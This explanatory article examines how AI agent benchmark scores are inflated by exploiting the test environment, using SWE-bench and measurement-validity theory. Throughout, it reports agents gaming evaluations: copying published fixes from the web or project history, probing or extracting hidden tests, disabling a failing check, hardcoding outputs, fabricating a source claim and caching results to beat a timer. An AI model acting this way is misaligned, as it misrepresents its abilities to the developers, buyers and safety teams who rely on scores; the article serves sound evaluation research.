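# Agent benchmark scores inflated by exploiting the test environment

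## How an agent benchmark turns an attempt into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, which lets researchers compare AI systems by a single number. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions, and a program compared the model's answers with a key. Agent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or a file editor. For each task, the agent works in a functioning computer environment to produce a result, such as a repaired program, which software then checks. The score is usually the share of tasks that pass the check.

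Agent benchmark scores can be too high because an agent can sometimes get credit without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, for example by finding the published answer or tampering with the scoring. Where this can happen depends on how the test runs, so it helps to follow a single task from start to finish.

### One task, from bug report to score

Many of the best-known scores come from SWE-bench and its offshoots. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the tasks from pull requests on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users there report bugs in "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then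 ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Each task gives the agent the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The human fix is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are used to grade the agent's attempt.

One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that its function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a well-made task.

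An attempt begins with the evaluation harness, the software that sets up the test, runs the agent and has the result marked. The harness starts a container, a walled-off space on a computer with its own files and programs, which holds the old, broken copy of SymPy. Those files and programs, together with the agent's permissions and whatever network access it has, are the environment. The model itself can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold: software that gives it a prompt and tools, carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results. A typical agent would now read the bug report, search the code for kernS, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and run the example again. The recorded sequence of what it did and what it saw is the trajectory. (The vocabulary varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has "grader" for the verifier described next, "transcript" for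 the trajectory and "agent harness" for the scaffold.)

The agent does not see the tests used to score its attempt. For kernS, the new test checks that the function turns the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the expression 2*x/(x-1). SWE-bench labels this a FAIL_TO_PASS test because it failed on the old code and passes with the human fix. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they catch an agent that repairs kernS in a way that breaks something else. The harness takes the agent's edits as a patch, a file listing the changed lines. It applies the patch to the project and runs the tests in a container, as SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes. The tests and the script that reads their output are the verifier. All the tests in both groups must pass, and there is no partial credit. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero.

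Each task then gets a 1 if the agent resolved it and a 0 if it did not, and the benchmark score is the average across all tasks. In a set of 500 tasks, a pass on kernS adds 0.2 percentage points. This calculation does not use the trajectory, so a 1 counts the same however the agent got it.

The score also measures the model and its scaffold together, so reporting it under the model's name alone leaves out part of what was tested. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

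### Other benchmarks, and who relies on the scores

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after hired software developers checked them for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, some of them kept private (Deng and Da, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Terminal-Bench tasks are whole jobs at the command line, such as building a Linux kernel or training a model. The current version has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In KernelBench, the agent writes kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip, and is scored on their correctness and speed.

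Other benchmarks test tasks other than programming. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, and its scripts inspect files, settings and databases afterwards. *WebArena* (2023) provides self-contained imitations of common kinds of website. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan a route between them and write it into a project's documentation. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a system to recover a hidden string. The research organisation METR maintains a time-horizon suite of tasks, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, and reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

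AI companies put benchmark scores in launch announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores then spread to sales decks, executive briefings and purchasing decisions. It gives the hypothetical example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. Investors also use the scores, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) adds that the scores have begun to affect policy.

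OpenAI also uses such results in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards a model needs. A buyer who trusts an inflated score ends up with a worse tool than expected, whereas a safety team that trusts one overestimates the model and may be more cautious as a result. A score that is too low could cause the team to miss a dangerous ability. When OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench in 2024, it was mainly worried about underestimating models.

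### Why an agent has more shortcuts than a test-taker

In a question-and-answer test, the model can only write an answer. It may have memorised the answer key during training, but it cannot search for the key during the test or alter the marking program.

The agent in the SymPy container can do much more. It can search for the fix, which is on the public internet because SymPy is open source and its maintainers repaired kernS years ago. The fix may also be in the project's version history inside the container. The agent can run code to list every file within reach and look for anything resembling a test or a solution. It can also change the environment in which it is tested. Its patch is itself code, and Wang and colleagues point out that SWE-bench runs the tests in the same container as that patch and relies on the output.

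*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional benchmark, BrokenBench, in which an agent has to find security holes in small programs. The benchmark's own container software, configuration files and scoring scripts may have holes too. If the target is carefully vetted cryptography and the benchmark runs on an average Linux machine, breaking the benchmark could well be easier than breaking the target. Kang attributes the problem to complexity. The environments need databases, containers and sometimes live websites, the graders have to handle long text and code, and either can contain bugs.

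Working with a shell and a browser is a large part of what an agent benchmark is meant to measure. Taking these tools away would remove most of the shortcuts, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test.

### Four reasons a score can mislead

People often confuse exploiting the environment with three other causes of inaccurate scores: random noise, training contamination and faulty tasks. These problems have largely different remedies. For example, repeating a test ten times averages out random noise, but it doesn't help if the agent can copy the answer on every run.

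An agent's score depends partly on luck. If an agent repairs kernS in six attempts out of ten, a laboratory that runs it once records either a full pass or a full failure, and neither reflects the 60% success rate. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds, at two settings of the models' randomness, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the randomness to zero did not eliminate the differences. An announced gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise. The noise can be larger on small benchmarks. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a single-run score can be as large as the square root of 0.25/N, where N is the number of tasks. That comes to 2.2 points for 500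 tasks and 5.3 for Terminal-Bench's 89. Noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, but publishing only the best of several runs biases the reported score upward.

Training contamination happens before the test starts. If the model's training data included the repaired version of SymPy, the agent could type the corrected lines from memory without diagnosing the bug. Securing the container would not prevent this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others about the benchmark's tasks over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. This shows that the models had been exposed to certain tasks, but it is much harder to say how many points of any model's score came from that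 exposure.

A task can also be faulty, which can lead to an undeserved pass or an undeserved failure. Suppose the hidden test for kernS checked only that the function no longer crashes. An agent that misunderstood the bug could make the function return the wrong expression and still pass. This would be an unearned pass, meaning one that does not show the intended skill, even though the agent never looked for a shortcut. A test can also be too strict, failing good work because it requires something the bug report never mentions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that were too strict. This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated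 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A minority of the faults were tests that were too loose. OpenAI's automated review found such tests in 4.1% of the public tasks, and its human reviewers named them as the main fault in 9.4%.

Suppose the container can reach the internet, and during the test the agent downloads a newer release of SymPy, opens the file that contains kernS and copies the function across. Every test passes, and better tests wouldn't catch the copying because the code is correct. But the agent has shown only that it can find and copy existing code. An exploit is a way to gain credit from the environment or the verifier while bypassing the skill the benchmark is meant to measure (the "construct", in the validity theory of educational testing). An exploited pass is a pass earned through an exploit.

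This behaviour is usually called reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The system hacks the reward if it finds a way to collect it without doing what its designers wanted. On a benchmark, the score serves as the reward, even when no one is training the model.

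The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Models also look for leaked answers outside famous benchmarks with known leaks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models unseen problems in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the fix, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Those searches could not inflate a score because there was nothing to find. Gui argues that the models learned to search this way in training, from reinforcement-learning environments built from real software projects that did leak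 the answer.

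## Stating what the score is supposed to mean

An agent that copies the repaired kernS from a newer SymPy release is doing what a sensible programmer would do for a company that just wants the bug fixed. The copied fix inflates a score only if people read the score as a measure of how well the agent diagnoses and repairs bugs itself. A benchmark's builders therefore have to decide what a pass should measure before anyone can separate exploited passes from legitimate ones. People who design exams and psychological tests have argued about this problem, which they call validity, for most of a century, and much of what they worked out applies to agents.

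### Validity belongs to the interpretation

The most influential account comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. He set it out in full in a 1989 book chapter and more briefly in the article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Messick applies the term "validity" to how people interpret and use test scores, whereas most people would call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. On his account, the same scores can support one interpretation and fail to support another.

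If an agent scores 70% on SWE-benchVerified, the claim "the tests passed on 350 of the 500 tasks" is hard to get wrong. "The agent can repair seven in ten bugs of this sort" needs much more support, and "the agent can do a junior developer's job" needs more still. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), written about high-stakes school exams, concludes that each new use of a test needs its own validation. If a company publishes a score to advertise a model, a safety team needs to validate that score separately before using it to choose safeguards.

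Messick also notes that scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting, so validity can change over time. For example, an agent benchmark that leaves the answers in a project's version history may give fair scores until agents start looking there, after which the scores are inflated even though the files haven't changed.

Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, the skill or trait it should measure. SWE-bench draws on 12 Python projects and only on changes that came with tests, so its scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would design a new program. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ systematically for reasons unrelated to the construct. He thinks every test has some of both. In agent benchmarks, reducing one can worsen the other. Cutting off the internet stops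 an agent from downloading the fix, but also from reading documentation, which is part of ordinary programming.

Irrelevant influences can push scores down or up. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading, so poor readers get scores that are too low. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified also make agents' scores too low. Irrelevant easiness arises when something in the format gives the answer away, or when some people already know the material. Messick mentions a reading passage that some candidates have read before and a sight-reading exercise that some musicians have practised.

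### How well exploits fit under irrelevant easiness

A fix left in the version history is an obvious extraneous clue, but clues can be much subtler. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, constructed a shortcut for a task in which the agent must work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data happened to list every variable after its causes. A method that considered only variables earlier in the list as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, although the order of a list has nothing to do with causal inference.

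Irrelevant easiness includes more than exploits. The National Research Council warns that pupils who practise on the actual exam questions can raise their scores without improving the skill being tested. The equivalent for a language model is training contamination, where benchmark questions appear in the training data.

Tampering with the verifier fits less well under irrelevant easiness. A candidate who spots a clue still answers the question, whereas an agent that rewrites the scoring script need not attempt the task. Messick also assumes honest marking in his examples. But the effect on the score is the same, so it seems reasonable to put tampering in the same category as long as nobody expects one remedy to work for both clues and tampering.

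The word "variance" is a smaller problem. Variance measures differences between test-takers, so an exploit that adds 15 points to every agent's score adds no variance, even though it makes every score too high.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as irrelevant, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Searching for existing code raises the same difficulty. If a builder says that a benchmark measures "software engineering", it is hard to call the search irrelevant, because engineers search for existing code all the time. The search can be called irrelevant if the stated construct is "diagnosing and repairing a bug that nobody has fixed yet".

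### What inflation does to levels and rankings

It helps to split a score into three parts:

observed score = intended skill + systematic irrelevant part + random error

The first part is the score the agent would get if only the intended skill could earn credit. The systematic part is positive when exploits add passes and negative when broken tests reject good work. Random error averages to zero over many runs.

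A score of 65 could be 50 points of skill plus 15 from exploits, or 70 points of skill minus 5 lost to faulty tests. The total doesn't show which, and more runs wouldn't either. Test designers call a score reliable if it comes out much the same each time, so an agent that copies the answer on every run will have a very reliable score.

Counting exploited passes can also overstate the systematic part. If an agent exploits 100 of 500 tasks but could have solved 60 of those 100 without exploits, the exploits have added 40 passes, or 8 percentage points, rather than 20.

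How much harm this does depends on the claim. The following numbers are invented, and they leave out random error:

| Model | Intended skill | Score if exploits add 15 points to every model | Score if exploits add 2, 5 and 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 65 | 52 |
| B | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 60 |

With equal inflation, A still leads B by five points and B still leads C by five, so someone who only wants to pick the best model can still do so. But anyone who reads A's score as "solves about two-thirds of these tasks" is wrong, and a safety policy that applies to models scoring 60 or more would cover A and B when it should cover neither. With unequal inflation, the scores are still wrong, and the weakest model also ranks first.

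Models that exploit the test environment at the same rate can still gain different amounts, so one can't assume that their scores are equally inflated. Suppose every model exploits 30% of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If S is a model's honest score as a fraction, its observed score is S + 0.3(1 − S). Weaker models gain more because they have more unsolved tasks to exploit. If A, B and C have honest scores of 50, 45 and 40, their observed scores are 65, 61.5 and 58. The order stays the same, but each five-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points, which is harder to distinguish from random noise. Different models may also exploit tasks at different rates.

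### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's theory is broad, and testers found it hard to apply. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed a more practical procedure: write the interpretation out as an argument, then check each step. Messick recounts an early example, a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane identified seven assumptions behind that one use. In the mature version, Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four kinds of inference. For a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified they would run roughly as follows:

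1. **Scoring** goes from what the agent did to a 1 or a 0. It assumes that a 1 means the patch really repairs the bug.
2. **Generalisation** goes from the 500 tasks to all the tasks that the builders might equally well have chosen. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains Kane's name for this larger set, the "universe of generalisation".
3. **Extrapolation** goes from tasks of that kind to work outside the test, such as new bugs in a company's own code.
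4. **Decision** goes from expected performance to an action, such as buying the agent or adding a safeguard before release.

An exploit can break the chain in different places. If the agent makes the test program report success regardless of what the code does, scoring fails at once, because a score of 1 no longer means that the patch works.

If the agent copies the human fix, the patch works, so scoring in the narrow sense holds. Generalisation may hold too, because if every task comes from a public project with a published fix, the agent will probably do just as well on another 500 tasks built the same way. Generalisation fails if only some of the possible tasks have answers the agent can find and those tasks are overrepresented in the 500. Extrapolation fails in either case, because a new bug in private code has no published fix to copy.

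Copying a patch arguably already breaks the scoring step, because a score of 1 should mean that the agent diagnosed the problem as well as produced a working patch. That interpretation is reasonable, but the benchmark's builder has to state it, because a verifier that only runs the patch can't check whether the agent made that diagnosis.

A builder who knows which step failed knows what to repair. Stricter tests can help when scoring fails, but a failure at extrapolation requires closing the leak. *Validation of educational assessments* lists a realistic setting as one kind of evidence for extrapolation. Using real projects makes an agent benchmark realistic but also brings in the published fixes.

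Freiesleben and Zezulka brought this approach to machine learning. On their account, a measurement and a set of assumptions together imply an inference, and researchers have to state and support the assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives three conditions that are enough to infer a model's expected error from a test set: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent random samples from one population, and there are enough of them. These conditions work well for an image classifier, which has no way to look up the answers during the test. An agent benchmark needs at least one more assumption, that the agent can't earn credit during the test without using the skill being measured.

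### The causal view

A rival school thinks this focus on interpretations is mistaken. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test that doesn't depend on anyone's arguments, and validation means finding out whether the test is valid.

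On this view, if the same agent with less debugging skill would still have copied the fix and passed, the skill made no difference and the pass is no evidence of it. Rerunning the same tasks with the leak closed comes fairly close to making this comparison in practice.

On the causal view, a strong correlation with scores on other benchmarks is a poor defence of a leaky benchmark. Borsboom has pointed out that height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, yet weighing people doesn't measure their height. Strong models may be better both at repairing bugs and at finding leaked fixes, so a benchmark that mostly rewarded finding leaks could still rank models in a plausible order. Agreement between several benchmarks is even weaker evidence if they all use public projects and leak in the same way.

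Taken literally, though, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because it only requires the attribute to be one of the things that affect the scores. A benchmark on which half the passes are copied would still qualify if differences in debugging skill caused some of the differences in the remaining results. A later version, *Rethinking psychological measurement validity*, requires a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". That is more sensible, but it brings back the question of how much is enough.

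It is also unclear whether a language model has a single attribute called "coding skill". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that the causal view requires real causal structures inside the model that match the construct, and that its supporters should stop saying benchmarks measure capabilities if nobody can show those structures. The paper prefers an older approach that defines a construct by its network of relations to other constructs and to observations. *Position* (2025), by contrast, adopts Borsboom's definition for AI tests and puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a test measures an attribute. A builder can get some of the benefit without settling the dispute, because closing a leak and watching the score requires no theory of what goes on inside the model.

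When an agent copies a fix, Kane's view allows the builder to keep the score and change the claim to something like "can obtain a working patch when one is available online". On Borsboom's view, the new wording may describe the result correctly, but it doesn't make the test a measure of debugging. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the views as complementary, with Borsboom's about what validity is and Kane's about how to justify an inference. That seems right for agent benchmarks, since Kane's method helps state the claim and Borsboom's helps test whether the skill produced the passes.

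### How the theory reached AI evaluation

Benchmark builders have been slow to use any of this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. About 78% of the 445 defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Almost half of those definitions were of concepts with many competing definitions or no clear one, so only about four papers in ten gave a widely accepted definition. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

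These percentages are rough because agreement between two reviewers who read the same paper averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so they show little about the latest agent benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", but their advice under that heading is mostly about difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a model may know the answer but fail because it can't produce the required format, so they suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. Exploits need the opposite check, for models that pass without the skill. Another of their recommendations, that builders can say what doesn't count when people disagree about a definition, applies directly to exploits. Their example is "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

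*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim instead of the benchmark. It distinguishes a criterion, which one can observe directly, from a construct, which one can't. Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only a little beyond that result. The claim that it has human-expert-level mathematical reasoning goes much further and needs correspondingly stronger evidence. The paper adds that a benchmark too weak to support the larger claim may still support the smaller one.

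Stating precisely what a score means can keep results usable when a benchmark turns out to leak answers. The claim "With internet access, the agent produced patches that passed the tests on 70% of these tasks" may still be true, and some buyers may care about exactly that. The danger is that this narrow claim appears in the technical report and a broader one in the sales presentation.

### Must the skill be necessary for credit?

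Shao and colleagues defined protocol validity specifically for agent benchmarks. By their definition, a score supports a claim about a capability only if the evaluation keeps that capability "necessary for success". The protocol includes the scoring and everything the agent can see and change.

The definition is more useful than asking whether the agent broke a rule, because an agent can inflate its score without breaking one. Shao and colleagues constructed a case in which a benchmark timed an algorithm after a warm-up run on the same inputs. The agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up, so the timer measured a lookup that took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results is ordinary good programming, and no rule forbade it, but the benchmark no longer measured the algorithm's speed. An agent may also edit a file without permission and gain nothing from it. Shao and colleagues record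 that as a breach of the rules and leave the score alone, unless undoing the edit would make an inflated score collapse.

The skill has to be broad enough to cover every honest method, because no single method is necessary. One programmer might repair kernS by tracing the crash line by line, another by comparing the function with a similar one, and a third by recognising a familiar kind of mistake. If the builder defines the skill as "finding the bug by tracing the code", an honest repair by comparison becomes a counterexample, and the benchmark fails the definition for no good reason. But if the builder widens the skill to "getting the tests to pass", tampering becomes an exercise of the skill, and nothing counts as an exploit.

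A sorting task from the study shows why this choice matters. The agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It submitted a publicly documented optimal network with 60 comparisons and received full credit. Its trajectory showed no independent search for a solution, and Shao and colleagues classed the score as misleading. They were right if the benchmark is meant to measure discovery, but if the aim were to supply the best available network, the published one would be the best possible answer. The type of problem also depends on how the agent got the network. If it looked the network up during the test, it exploited a badly chosen task. If it remembered the network from training, the pass was unearned, but the cause was contamination.

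An agent can also pass by luck. Someone with no knowledge can guess the answer to a true-or-false question, so answering correctly never strictly requires the skill. Few agents will repair SymPy by accident, but a lucky change could pass a check that only tests whether the function still crashes. A workable requirement would be that an agent without the skill has only a small chance of passing, and the builder would have to say how small.

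The definition also covers only one side of validity. A benchmark with tests so faulty that nobody could pass would satisfy it, because no one could earn credit without the skill. Shao and colleagues do say "only if", so necessity is one requirement among several. This requirement guards against irrelevant easiness, but irrelevant difficulty and poor coverage need separate checks.

Finally, a shortcut may exist without any agent using it. Strictly speaking, a readable answer file means agents no longer need the skill, but if an agent never opens the file, its score is unaffected. Shao and colleagues accept this for individual runs. Builders should still close the leak, since the next agent may open the file.

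The requirement that an agent can earn credit only if it has the skill is too strict if read literally. It works if the stated skill covers every honest method and the builder accepts a small chance that an agent passes by luck. In practice, this means every realistic way to earn credit should depend on the skill. Builders need to write down what the skill is before they can apply this test.

### An interpretation statement for a coding benchmark

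Before judging a run, Shao and colleagues reconstruct the intended task, the resources the agent may use, the information it should not have and the scoring rule. Builders can save everyone the reconstruction by publishing this information with the benchmark. A statement for SWE-bench Verified might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score estimates how often this model, with this scaffold, can diagnose and repair a bug in one attempt, given a written report and the code from before the fix. It covers bugs like those in the set, which come from 12 popular Python projects. Any correct repair counts, including one that differs from the human fix. |
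| Allowed resources | The agent may use the old code, its documentation, its existing tests and its history up to that point. It may run commands, write its own tests and use general programming knowledge. |
| Withheld information | The agent should not have the human fix, the tests that came with it, later versions of the project or the discussion of the fix. |
| Excluded routes to credit | A pass does not support the claim if the agent took the repair from a later version or from the web, read the hidden tests, changed how the tests run or report their results, or wrote code that works only on the tests' particular inputs. The same goes for any other route that an agent without the skill could use. |

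The last sentence of the table is general because no list of exploits is ever complete. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, tells agents to avoid particular problems, such as leaked data and duplicated examples, and then rules out "any strategy that would make the visible benchmark score a misleading estimate" of how well the work generalises. People can disagree about what a general rule covers, but with only a list, the agent or its developer would be encouraged to look for exploits that it missed.

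The statement settles some otherwise arguable cases. If an agent adapts a similar function from elsewhere in the old SymPy code, its pass counts, because reusing nearby code is a normal way to repair a bug. The pass doesn't count if the agent downloads the next SymPy release, even if it adapts the code carefully and produces an excellent patch.

Memory is harder to deal with because a model may have seen the human fix in training, and the table allows general programming knowledge but not that fix. The builder should therefore add that the claim assumes the model did not memorise the repairs, and should look for separate evidence on whether it did.

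If the builder later finds that the containers had internet access, the statement also shows what has to change. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure ends with narrowing an inference to what the evidence supports. Unless someone checks where the patches came from or runs the tasks again offline, the builder can claim only that the agent "can produce a patch that passes the tests, either by writing it or by finding it". That might satisfy a company that mainly wants known bugs fixed in open-source software, but a company with private code would still not know how many of its bugs the agent could repair.

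## Deciding what counts as an exploit and telling the agent

An interpretation statement excludes, in general terms, some ways of earning credit, but someone still has to apply it to particular attempts. Researchers who do this use different definitions, so they can disagree about whether the same attempt is cheating. The builder also has to decide what to tell the agent, because the agent may break a rule it hasn't been told about.

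### Three working definitions

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

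This definition is easy to apply when there is a written rule. Without one, someone has to decide whether a feature of the environment is a bug and what the "expected" constraints were. The agent may not have known what the evaluators expected.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from Scale AI, look only at passes. They call a pass unearned if the solution doesn't reflect the intended capability. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the trajectory gives evidence of three things:

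- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation in some concrete way, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so. Luo and colleagues waive this condition for acts that are deceptive by nature.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the mechanism affected the grading or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

Shao and colleagues describe a chain of events: Expose, Exploit, Mislead. The benchmark exposes information or control that the agent should not have had, the agent uses it to gain credit, and the resulting score overstates the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. They record the agent's involvement separately, on a scale from "none" through "passive" and "active" to "engineered", meaning the agent built something to take advantage of the exposure. A score can be misleading without any intent, and even when the agent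 exploited nothing, because a faulty verifier may award credit by itself.

The term "exploited pass" is narrower than Luo and colleagues' "unearned pass", because the agent must have used a shortcut. It is broader than their "violation", because it doesn't require proof that the agent knew the shortcut was not allowed.

### Why blame needs intent and measurement does not

Suppose two agents copy the kernS repair from a newer release of SymPy. One went looking for the fix. The other installed the release to get a missing package, opened the file to check how a function worked and came across the repaired code. Accusing the second agent of cheating would be unfair. But neither agent has shown that it can diagnose the bug, and each pass adds the same 0.2 percentage points to a SWE-bench Verified score.

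Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US standards agency NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't mention what the model understood. NIST adds that validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. That is a sensible rule for scoring, but "cheating" is an unfortunate word for it because most people will hear an accusation.

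Intent is also hard to establish. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood what was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. Human reviewers disagree too. In Luo and colleagues' study, two authors independently labelled 39 passes. They agreed on 34 when they only had to say whether the pass was legitimate, and on 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes.

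If a builder removed only the passes where intent to exploit was proven, the score would still include every other unearned pass. One agent in Luo and colleagues' study fetched a web page but received only an introductory fragment. It then claimed the article directly stated that an artwork was number 17 on the page's list, and it passed. Luo and colleagues suspect fabrication, but they found no evidence that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading, so they recorded an unearned pass and no violation. Another agent wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file, although the marking criteria required an existing one. The verifier should have caught the misplaced tests, even though putting them there was hardly dishonest.

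Intent is still worth recording, because an agent that knowingly breaks rules is less suitable for real work than one that misreads them. For each pass, the builder should record separately whether it shows the skill and whether the agent knowingly broke a rule. A claim about skill depends only on the first.

### Five hard cases

For a benchmark that is meant to measure the agent's own problem-solving, the definitions give roughly these verdicts:

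| What the agent does | Cheating, for METR? | Violation, for Luo and colleagues? | Misleading score, for Shao and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a known fix from the web | Yes if the task disallowed it, otherwise debatable | Yes if the trajectory shows that the agent knowingly sought it | Yes |
| Returns a cached result in a speed test | Yes if the repeated inputs count as a bug | Only with evidence that the agent meant to beat the timer | Yes |
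| Hardcodes an expected output | Yes if it exploits a bug or breaks a rule | Only with evidence that the agent knew what it was doing | Yes |
| Finds a flag by an unplanned route | Depends on the task's rules | Depends on the rules and what the agent understood | Depends on the skill claimed |
| Submits nothing and gets full credit | No | No, but the pass is unearned | Yes |

**Searching for a known fix.** NIST used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install packages. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how OpenAI's o3 used that access to download the current version of the function it was supposed to repair. Banning all searches would be too strict, since programmers look things up constantly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, allows searches for a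 general technique, such as an attack on a type of encryption, but not for the published solution to the particular challenge. It counts a forbidden search as cheating even if the search finds nothing. That makes sense for measuring how inclined a model is to cheat, but a fruitless search doesn't inflate the score.

**Reusing a cached result.** The program that saved its answers during an untimed warm-up and looked them up during the timed run might suit a customer who often repeats the same calculation. It is misleading only as a measure of the algorithm's speed. Establishing intent would require knowing whether the agent added the cache because it noticed the repeated inputs or because caching is a common habit, and the code could be identical in both cases.

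**Hardcoding an expected output.** An agent could make kernS return the right answer for (2*x)/(x-1) and leave it broken for similar expressions. Correct solutions often contain constants and lookup tables, so a useful check is whether the code works on inputs the tests don't include. In one Terminal-Bench task that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent had learned the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that happened to produce a result with the same six characters. Nothing in the task justified that constant, so they classed the pass as a violation. In a case from NIST, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix an error raised by a failing check and instead disabled the check. That pass is also unearned, although it is less clear whether the model was trying to fool the tests or just programming badly.

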